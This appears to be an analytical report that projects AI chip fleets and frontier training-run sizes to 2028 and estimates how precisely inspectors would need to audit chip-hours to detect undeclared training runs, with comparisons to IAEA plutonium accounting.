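Google's fleet grew faster than the world's in 2025, at about 3.7-fold, but its growth looks slower in 2026. To grow 2.6-fold from 5 million H100e, it would have to add 8 million. Broadcom shipped about 1 million H100e of TPUs in the second quarter and 2 million in the third. If the first quarter matched the second and the fourth matched the third, the year's total would be 6 million. Subtracting 10% to 20% for Anthropic and adding nearly 2 million H100e of Nvidia chips (9% of Nvidia's likely output) gives about 7 million. Google's fleet would then grow 2.3-fold to 2.5-fold, so 2.6-fold is slightly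 optimistic unless shipments rose again in the fourth quarter.

These rates are based on peak 8-bit speed, which overstates growth for some kinds of training and understates it for others. A 16-bit run on Rubin chips takes up about 2.2 times as many H100e as the same run on H100s, so a fleet adding Rubins gains 16-bit capacity more slowly than its H100e total suggests.

Reinforcement learning may benefit more than the 8-bit figure implies because, like serving users, it depends heavily on memory for speed. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If a fleet's capacity for reinforcement learning grew as fast, a run that is mostly reinforcement learning could grow fivefold a year and still take almost the same share of the fleet.

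That is the most favourable case. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, a Russian trade-press article on the estimate, Nvidia's GB300 chip delivered only about half the capacity that Epoch AI had calculated in a test on one model. Much of the growth also came from a single change of chip generation. The GB300 has eight times the agent-serving capacity of the older H200, but Rubin has only about 2.2 times that of the GB300.

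### How fast the largest runs grow

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. Data are sparse after early 2025, so it is unclear whether that pace has continued. If it had, someone would have trained a model with 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026, five times as much as Grok 4 a year earlier, but no public source confirms such a model.

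### Three projections to 2028

The table assumes a Google-sized fleet of 5 million H100e at the end of 2025 that grows 2.6-fold a year. It compares this fleet with three training runs: one that stays at 10^26 FLOP, one that stays at 10^27 FLOP, and one that starts at the size of Grok 4 and grows fivefold a year. Each share is the fraction of the fleet that a run occupies while it is under way, assuming it lasts 90 days and trains in 16 bits at 30% utilisation.

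| Year-end | Fleet (H100e) | Fixed 10^26 run | Fixed 10^27 run | Growing run (FLOP) | Growing run's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 million | 0.87% | 8.7% | 5 × 10^26 | 4.3% |
| 2026 | 13 million | 0.33% | 3.3% | 2.5 × 10^27 | 8.3% |
| 2027 | 34 million | 0.13% | 1.3% | 1.3 × 10^28 | 16% |
| 2028 | 88 million | 0.05% | 0.5% | 6.3 × 10^28 | 31% |

A run that just crosses a fixed legal threshold takes a smaller share of a company's chips each year as the fleet grows, so it becomes harder to see in the company's totals. A fleet that grows 2.6-fold a year takes about 2.4 years to grow tenfold. At that rate, a 10^27 run in mid-2028 would take the same share of Google's chips as a 10^26 run did at the end of 2025.

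By contrast, the share taken by the largest runs nearly doubles each year. The growing run would need 27 million H100e at the end of 2028, more than all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. It would use about 12% of the fleet's chip-hours that year. If the run and the fleet both kept growing on trend, the run would outgrow the whole fleet in late 2030, so at least one of the trends has to change before then.

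The growing run's share depends heavily on the two growth rates. The next table gives that share at the end of 2028 for other combinations of rates.

| Growth of the run per year | Fleet grows 2.3-fold | Fleet grows 2.6-fold | Fleet grows 3.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | 17% | 12% | 5.6% |
| 4-fold | 23% | 16% | 7.7% |
| 5-fold | 44% | 31% | 15% |
| 6-fold | 77% | 53% | 26% |

The share rises in every case, though the 2028 estimates differ by a factor of nearly 14. It would fall only if runs grew more slowly than the fleet.

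### Why runs may grow more slowly

Developers don't always use more compute to train their next model. A 2025 article listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* argues that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. According to the article's title, GPT-6 "probably won't" do the same. If growth paused in this way and the largest run at the end of 2026 were still the size of Grok 4, it would take 1.7% of the fleet instead of 8.3%.

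Part of the past growth also came from longer runs. Run length has grown about 1.4-fold a year and may soon reach its economic limit. If longer training and more computing power per day explain all of the fivefold yearly growth in total FLOP, computing power grew about 3.6-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.4). Once runs stop getting longer, total FLOP would also grow 3.6-fold a year, unless developers added chips faster. The table above gives a share of 12% at the end of 2028 for 3.6-fold growth.

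The forum contributor who estimated 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a leading 2026 model also forecasts growth below the fivefold trend. The forecast is 6 × 10^27 for a 2027 model, 2 × 10^28 for 2028 and 8 × 10^28 for 2029. It keeps the precision and utilisation of the 2026 estimate and guesses that the power a leading developer could give to one run rises from 300 megawatts to 5 gigawatts. On those assumptions, training each model on the chips available at the end of the previous year would take the following shares of the Google-sized fleet:

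| Model year | Pre-training FLOP | H100e for 90 days | Share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 0.2 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 6 × 10^27 | 1.0 million | 7% |
| 2028 | 2 × 10^28 | 3.2 million | 10% |
| 2029 | 8 × 10^28 | 13 million | 15% |

These shares also rise every year, but by the end of 2028 they are half those implied by the fivefold trend. The forecast is informal, and developers have confirmed none of its figures. Its advantage is that it starts from the power companies might actually have.

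Cost is another reason to expect slower growth. At $1.50 to $3.00 per H100-hour, a run of 6.3 × 10^28 FLOP would cost $88 billion to $175 billion. If computing became 30% more cost-effective each year, the run would still cost $40 billion to $80 billion at the end of 2028. OpenAI's entire computing budget for 2026 is about $50 billion. Training in 8 bits could halve the cost, but a single run would still be very expensive.

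The growing run would also be too big for any one site. Epoch AI lists Meta's Hyperion as the largest site planned for the start of 2028, with 3.7 million H100e. The run would need 5.4 million then, so it would have to use several sites or take more than four months on all of Hyperion. But a 10^27 run would occupy 12% of Hyperion, compared with 56% of Meta's largest site in November 2026. It would occupy 22% of Google's planned Goodnight site, which should have 2 million H100e by October 2027.

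### Whether companies can pay for larger fleets

Fleet growth of 2.6-fold a year would require capex to rise by between 64% and 100% a year, depending on how fast computing capacity per dollar improves. The lower figure assumes that the 2025 rate continues. New computing capacity grew 2.7-fold that year while hyperscalers' capex rose about 70%, according to Epoch AI, so each dollar of capex corresponded to about 1.6 times as much new capacity as the year before. The higher figure uses Epoch AI's longer-run figure for the improvement in chips' cost-effectiveness, about 30% a year. The four companies plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026, so at these growth rates their total for 2028 would be roughly $2 trillion to $3 trillion.

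Analysts forecast much less. FactSet (2026) reported estimates that five hyperscalers would spend more than $690 billion in the 2026 financial year, rising to more than $900 billion a year by 2028, with the fastest percentage growth in 2026. But analysts' recent forecasts have been far too low. Wall Street's consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Fitzgerald now thinks the four companies are likely to spend a trillion dollars in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slows down.

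The companies are already running short of cash from their own operations. Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of the four companies and Oracle from 2023 to early 2026. Capex was growing about 70% a year, and operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment, about 23%. On those trends, capex overtakes operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI stresses that this is an extrapolation, and that a different starting date moves the crossing by about a quarter either way.

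The trend had capex exceeding operating cash flow at Amazon in mid-2026, Alphabet in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in 2028. Alphabet and Meta got there sooner. In the third quarter of 2026, free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) was −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion at Alphabet and −$2.1 billion at Meta, while Microsoft still had $18.6 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. One quarter can mislead, since Alphabet had also paid a European fine and bought inventory for its TPU sales. But the four companies' combined free cash flow over twelve months also fell, from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, by Fitzgerald's calculation.

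A company with negative free cash flow can still buy chips, but it has to use savings or raise money from investors. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) noted that Meta still had over $82 billion in cash and securities. Finance.ua has since reported that Meta plans to sell $95 billion of securities and Alphabet $85 billion. Investors may become less willing to fund this spending. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reported that Alphabet lost about $500 billion of market value in a day after its October results, though weak search revenue was part of the reason. CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026) reported that Amazon's shares fell too, but that its chief executive expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027.

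In a slower case, capex reaches $1 trillion in 2027 and stays there in 2028, and each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year. The Google-sized fleet would then have about 27 million H100e at the end of 2027 and 46 million at the end of 2028, about half the 88 million in the main projection. A fixed 10^27 run would take 0.9% of the fleet at the end of 2028 instead of 0.5%. The growing run would take 59%, which no company would plausibly allow, so a financing limit would probably slow the largest runs along with the fleets.

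### Developers that grow faster than the industry

OpenAI's computing power has been growing faster than the hyperscalers' fleets. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, which is roughly fourfold growth a year. The world's stock tripled in 2025. If OpenAI's stock kept growing fourfold a year, training runs that started at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and grew fivefold a year would take 12% of its chips at the end of 2025, 16% a year later and 19% at the end of 2027. Their share of a Google-sized fleet would nearly quadruple over the same period.

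Tenants can grow like this only by using a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15% to 20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies with a combined 20% share that quadruple their computing power each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can't grow much faster than the industry. Epoch AI calculates that continuing to quadruple would then require capex to more than double every year, which it considers feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

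Some of the tenants' new chips won't belong to any of the four hyperscalers, so training runs on them would take no share of a hyperscaler's fleet. Broadcom has arranged with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN. That would be 13 to 28 million H100e if the new sites hold as many per gigawatt as New Carlisle and Lake Mariner do.

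### Algorithmic progress

Better training methods reduce the FLOP needed to reach a given level of performance, so developers can train a better model with the same computing power or an equally good one with less. A regulator watching for runs of a fixed size would count the run that uses less computing power as smaller, even though its model is just as capable.

Epoch AI's central estimate is that training methods improve about threefold a year. Its researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months, or improvements of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. The estimate is based on language models' text-prediction scores up to 2023, so it leaves out most of the recent gains from reinforcement learning.

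The next table applies these rates to a run that matches a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2025. It assumes the main projection's fleet, which grows 2.6-fold a year. Each cell gives the FLOP needed and the run's share of the fleet at one time.

| Year-end | Methods improve 1.8-fold a year | 3-fold | 5.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 × 10^26 (4.3%) | 5 × 10^26 (4.3%) | 5 × 10^26 (4.3%) |
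| 2026 | 2.8 × 10^26 (0.93%) | 1.7 × 10^26 (0.56%) | 9.4 × 10^25 (0.31%) |
| 2027 | 1.5 × 10^26 (0.20%) | 5.6 × 10^25 (0.071%) | 1.8 × 10^25 (0.023%) |
| 2028 | 8.6 × 10^25 (0.042%) | 1.9 × 10^25 (0.009%) | 3.4 × 10^24 (0.002%) |

At the central rate, matching today's frontier performance would take about 8,000 H100s for 90 days at the end of 2028, compared with 217,000 at the end of 2025. The required FLOP would fall below the 10^26 threshold of California and New York in mid-2027 and below the European 10^25 threshold in mid-2029. At the fastest rate, it would fall below both before the end of 2028. The 2028 share varies by a factor of about 25 across the range of rates, more than it varies with the uncertainty about the size of Google's fleet, but it is below 0.05% in every column.

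The calculation assumes that the developer has the improved methods. Leading laboratories keep many of them secret, and finding them takes experiments that use a lot of computing power. A developer without them would need more FLOP than the table lists.

Other measures of falling costs can't replace these estimates. Epoch AI found that the price of using a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year. That is the price of running models, not training them, and its fall reflects cheaper chips and lower profit margins as well as better methods.

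Smaller developers catch up with the frontier quickly. In October 2026, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Z.ai's reported spending on research compute in the year to June 2025 would have paid for only about one 10^26 FLOP training run. Its budget has probably grown since then, and it may have trained partly on the outputs of stronger models, so this case doesn't isolate the effect of algorithmic progress.

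## How exact an audit of chip use would have to be

Training runs are hard to find in companies' capacity plans, chip orders and accounts because companies draw these up for their own purposes. An inspector with access to a company's data centres could make a better record by adding up the computing done for every declared use and comparing the total with the most the chips could have done. An undeclared run might fit within the difference.

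### How much training fits in the unexplained part

The largest run that could fit is:

FLOP = unexplained fraction × number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

A fleet of 5 million H100e, about the size of Google's at the end of 2025, could do 4.7 × 10^28 FLOP of 16-bit training in a year at 30% utilisation. If the inspector can't account for 1% of that, the unexplained part is enough for a run of 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of Grok-3's. The inspector can rule out a run only if the unexplained part is smaller than the run's share of the year's chip-hours.

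| Fleet and type of training | FLOP that fit in 1% unexplained | To rule out 10^25 | To rule out 10^26 | To rule out 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-sized, 5 million H100e, 16-bit, 30% utilisation | 4.7 × 10^26 | 0.021% | 0.21% | 2.1% |
| Meta-sized, 2.31 million, same training | 2.2 × 10^26 | 0.046% | 0.46% | 4.6% |
| Google-sized, 8-bit, 50% utilisation | 1.6 × 10^27 | 0.0064% | 0.064% | 0.64% |
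| Meta-sized, 8-bit, 50% utilisation | 7.2 × 10^26 | 0.014% | 0.14% | 1.4% |
| 13 million H100e, 16-bit, 30% utilisation | 1.2 × 10^27 | 0.008% | 0.08% | 0.8% |

The 8-bit rows matter because an inspector can't assume that an undeclared run would be inefficient. The last row uses the projected size of Google's fleet at the end of 2026, and the audit has to become more exact as the fleet grows.

The typical error in the account has to be smaller than these limits, because an inspector also wants to avoid accusing honest companies. If the errors follow a normal distribution around zero, the inspector has to ignore any gap smaller than about 1.65 standard deviations to keep false alarms to 5% of honest years. A real run has to exceed that threshold by another 1.65 standard deviations, for a total of about 3.3, to be caught 95% of the time. For a 10^26 run in the Google-sized fleet, the standard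 deviation can be at most 0.065% of the year's chip-hours.

Auditing chip use every quarter instead of once a year makes short runs easier to notice. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would take 0.87% of the fleet's chip-hours in that quarter, compared with 0.21% over the year. But if the same run were spread evenly over the whole year, it would take only 0.21% of each quarter's chip-hours.

### Counting chips and counting work

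The inspector needs to know how many chips there are and how long each has been working. About 10,700 H100s running all year at 30% utilisation could do a 10^26 FLOP training run, so a count that missed that many chips could miss such a run. The public estimate of Google's fleet is uncertain by more than 700,000 H100e in each direction, so it can't replace a count on site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors check each chip's unique identifier, while cameras and monitored entrances confirm that no chips leave. Scher and Thiergart think the identifier checks could be ready within a year and the monitored entrances within two.

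Start dates need almost as much care. Amazon was installing about 6,200 chips a day in October 2026. If its records put every chip's start date one day late for a year, the audit would miss between 1.5 million and 5.7 million H100e-days, depending on the type of chip, compared with the 3.9 million that a 10^26 FLOP training run uses.

It is much harder to work out how many chip-hours the declared jobs should have taken. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe three ways to do this with sensors outside the chips:

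- Count the hours in which chips were active. Divide the declared operations by the chips' peak speed and a high estimate of utilisation to find how many of those hours the declared work explains.
- Estimate the operations the chips performed from their power draw and other measurements, then compare the result with the declared operations.
- Match the physical pattern of each job, such as its changes in power draw, with the pattern inspectors expect from work they have already verified.

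Companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, so counting active hours should be fairly easy. Utilisation is harder to estimate, because it can range from below 1% to about 90% depending on the work, the hardware and the software.

A small error in estimated utilisation can leave room for a very large run. Suppose every job on the Google-sized fleet ran at 30% utilisation and the inspector assumed 31%. The declared work would seem to need 3.2% fewer chip-hours than it used, which is enough for an undeclared run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Ruling out a 10^26 run would require knowing the fleet's average utilisation to within 0.06 percentage points. The speed of a single job can vary by more than that. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that its Llama 3 training ran 1% to 2% faster or slower depending on the time of day.

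A cautious inspector could assume a high utilisation, so that an unusually efficient company couldn't do extra work unnoticed. But honest companies with less efficient software would then fail the audit. A declared 10^26 run at 30% utilisation uses about 94 million H100-hours. An inspector who assumed 50% would accept only 56 million of those and treat the other 37 million as unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest using the best utilisation that companies achieve in practice, and giving technical help to those that fall short.

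The number of operations can also be ambiguous. During training, chips often repeat calculations because that is quicker than fetching saved results from memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer that declares a run of 10^25 FLOP on chips that actually performed 1.5 × 10^25. The developer's figure is correct for the model, but an inspector who measured the chips' operations would count 50% more. The inspector could forbid the repetition, but this would make training considerably less efficient.

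The European Commission allows a 30% margin of error for a model's training compute. That may be good enough for deciding whether a rule applies to the model, but it is much too loose for a fleet audit. If a company did ten runs of 10^26 FLOP and declared 30% too much for each, the audit would count 3 × 10^26 FLOP of work that never happened.

### The comparison with plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, calls the gap in a plant's accounts "material unaccounted for", or MUF. The US Department of Energy reproduces the agency's formula:

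MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is what the plant has received or produced since then, Y is what has left, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. The part in brackets is how much the plant should have, and subtracting PE gives the shortfall.

The IAEA treats separate, countable items differently from material handled in bulk. If a site stores only items such as sealed fuel rods, its material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other result needs investigating. A plant that dissolves and processes material is expected to have a non-zero MUF, because every measurement has some error. The plant's operator combines the errors in the four terms to calculate the uncertainty of the MUF.

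An audit of a chip fleet would involve both item and bulk accounting. Chips are items, so a careful count should have no discrepancy. The work they do is more like bulk material, because inspectors have to estimate most of it.

A Japanese nuclear plant at Tokaimura shows how large a discrepancy can become when material is measured in bulk. The plant had extracted 6,890 kilograms of plutonium from spent fuel since 1977, which was 206 kilograms (2.9%) less than originally estimated, according to Dawn's *Plutonium ‘missing’ at Japanese N-plant* (2003). A government official blamed most of the shortfall on poor measurement and miscalculation. The missing plutonium would have been enough for about 25 bombs.

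The same percentage error matters more at a bigger plant. Greenpeace's *Risks to soar with new Japanese nuclear plant* (2002), published as part of its campaign against the Rokkasho plant, put the plant's capacity at up to 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. If Rokkasho measured no better than Tokaimura did, its error of 2.9% would be about 230 kilograms in one year, more than Tokaimura's shortfall over 25 years. The newer plant probably measures better than that. But to keep the yearly discrepancy below the 8 kilograms or so needed for one bomb, Rokkasho would have to measure its output to within 0.1%, while Tokaimura, which averaged about 275 kilograms a year, could have had an error of 2.9%.

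Small errors can also build up over time. CNIC's *Data*, published by a Japanese citizens' group, warned that a plant's yearly discrepancy might be too small for a bomb while the total over several years was large enough. In other years the plant might seem to have produced more than it took in. Random errors like these partly cancel out over time, but a constant bias doesn't. In an audit of chips, if the inspector's utilisation figure is always slightly too high, the unexplained hours keep accumulating.

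But plutonium, unlike computation, remains in existence, so when a result is unclear the IAEA can have a plant measure its whole inventory again, though this is slow and expensive. Inspectors can't remeasure past chip-hours, so they have to rely on records from the time or repeat some of the computation.

Chip-hours are also harder to combine than plutonium. Someone could collect small amounts of plutonium over several years, whereas a large training run needs many well-connected chips at the same time. An unexplained 0.2% made up of idle minutes across dozens of sites is therefore much less worrying than the same 0.2% in one building. This helps the inspector, who can check where and when the unexplained hours occurred as well as how many there were. Scher and Thiergart expect this advantage to shrink as methods for training across several sites improve.

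The other important difference favours the company being inspected. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays about the same and a plant has a fixed capacity, but AI fleets are growing quickly and better methods reduce the FLOP needed for a given level of performance. A level of audit accuracy that is enough this year may therefore be inadequate next year.

### Inspections and spot checks

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements don't depend on a single fleet-wide total. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Seven include inspectors at data centres, six include challenge inspections (which another party can demand when it suspects a violation), five require reports on how companies use their chips, and three involve re-running declared work.

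Re-running parts of the declared work could reduce the need to measure chip use exactly. In the version Scher and Thiergart describe, a data-centre operator keeps a registry of its jobs, including the data, settings and saved intermediate versions of each model. Inspectors choose small parts of a declared run and repeat them in a data centre that both sides trust. If the results match, the company probably did the work it declared.

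The number of checks depends on the share of chip time that might be falsely declared. Suppose a run takes a share s of the year's chip-hours and the company has declared that time as other work. If inspectors check n slices of chip time at random, the chance that at least one comes from the run is:

1 − (1 − s)^n

Inspectors would need about 1,400 checks for a 95% chance of finding a 10^26 run in the Google-sized fleet, about 140 for a 10^27 run, and about 14,000 for a 10^25 run. For Meta's smaller fleet, the numbers are a little under half as large. Around a thousand checks a year seems much more achievable than measuring a fleet's work to within 0.2%.

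The calculation assumes that every check gives a clear answer. If one in a thousand checks of honest jobs failed by accident, 1,400 checks a year would produce one or two false alarms, which inspectors could probably investigate individually. Rounding differences can make even an honest job hard to repeat exactly. Baker and colleagues think developers can remove this variation fairly easily when a finished model is answering questions. They say that in some training experiments the variation was small compared with the signs of a false declaration.

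Spot checks can show that a declared job didn't happen, but not what the chips were doing during hours for which the company declared nothing, so the audit still needs a reliable count of active chip-hours. Power meters might help with this and with identifying the type of work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports detecting at least 96% of openly run training in simulated data-centre readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

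Hyperscalers would be unusually hard to check in this way because much of the declared work belongs to their customers. Repeating a customer's job means storing its data, which might include medical records or government secrets. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add only about 0.01% to the cost of processing the data, so confidentiality is the bigger obstacle. They suggest exempting small customers but concede that this would make the account of chip use less precise.

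### Making the audited fleet smaller

An inspector can rule out a large training run by showing that most of a fleet's chips couldn't have taken part, without explaining everything the fleet does. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. A group could still answer users' questions in text, but the slow connections would prevent it from contributing efficiently to a large run. Inspectors could check the network equipment without seeing any of the company's code.

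The audit would be much easier if inspectors could exclude all of Google's chips except those of its AI laboratory, which had roughly 1.58 million H100e at the end of 2025. They would then need to account for the laboratory's chip use to within 0.07% to rule out a 10^25 run, 0.7% for 10^26 and 7% for 10^27. Their accounting would probably be accurate enough to detect a 10^27 run, and might be accurate enough for a 10^26 run.

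However, the company would lose flexibility that hyperscalers value. Google couldn't quickly move a restricted group from serving users to training. The slow connections could also interfere with services that handle images or video. Scher and Thiergart add that new training methods might need less communication between chips, which would weaken the restriction.

### What the proposals concede about large fleets

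Baker and colleagues say that sensors outside the chips are best suited to situations where "significant error bars are acceptable" and a small undeclared fraction of computing isn't a major concern. They expect this imprecision to become harder to accept as fleets grow and powerful models need less computation. To keep errors as small as possible, inspectors might need a sensor on every chip, which would take millions of devices. One sensor per rack of servers would be cheaper but less precise.

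Security features built into the chips could eventually leave less uncertainty than external sensors, but inspectors would first need to be sure that nobody could tamper with the features. Chips that weren't secure enough might have to be replaced. As an illustration, Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

They limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. The lower end of that scope is close to the European threshold, since 4,300 H100s can do a 10^25 FLOP run in 90 days. They say it may be more practical to start at hundreds of thousands of chips. A 90-day run on 200,000 H100s would be about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and use 1% of the Google-sized fleet's yearly chip-hours, which would be much easier to account for. But starting there would miss runs that only just crossed the European, Californian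 or New York thresholds.

Some proposed treaties would require a far more exact audit. The four in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison that set a limit on training would prohibit runs above 10^24, 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. To enforce the 10^24 limit, an inspector would have to account for all but 0.002% of the Google-sized fleet's computation. One proposal would also monitor training from 10^22 FLOP, which is about as much as a single H100 can do in a year and too little to detect from any fleet-wide total.

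Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a lower threshold wouldn't by itself weaken an inspection system if the system monitored each chip individually. That is right if the monitoring shows clearly what every chip is doing. If it leaves a small uncertainty about each one, the total across millions of chips could be enough to hide a large run. They say it is "an open question" whether outside sensors can cover every chip that lacks built-in security. As a last resort, inspectors could have the chips switched off. This would be conclusive but very costly for a company whose customers were using them.

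A perfect audit of declared chips would miss any undeclared ones. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten found that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100e could be traced to a particular company. They think further work could identify the owners of most of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A 90-day training run of 10^27 FLOP needs fewer than half that many, if they are well enough connected.

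Employees might report an undeclared run whether it used 20% of the company's chips or 0.2%, and large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people. Baker and colleagues recommend protected ways for staff to report violations, and interviews in which inspectors ask employees whether the declarations match their own work. They are unsure how well this would work against an organisation that shared information with only a few loyal employees.

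An audit of a large fleet will nearly always leave something unexplained, so inspectors need a procedure for handling gaps. Baker and colleagues suggest that they first ask the company for an explanation, then focus on the site or project in doubt, and only later demand more intrusive access or a temporary shutdown. For a fleet the size of Google's, a 1% gap would justify at least the first two steps, because it leaves room for four runs of 10^26 FLOP.
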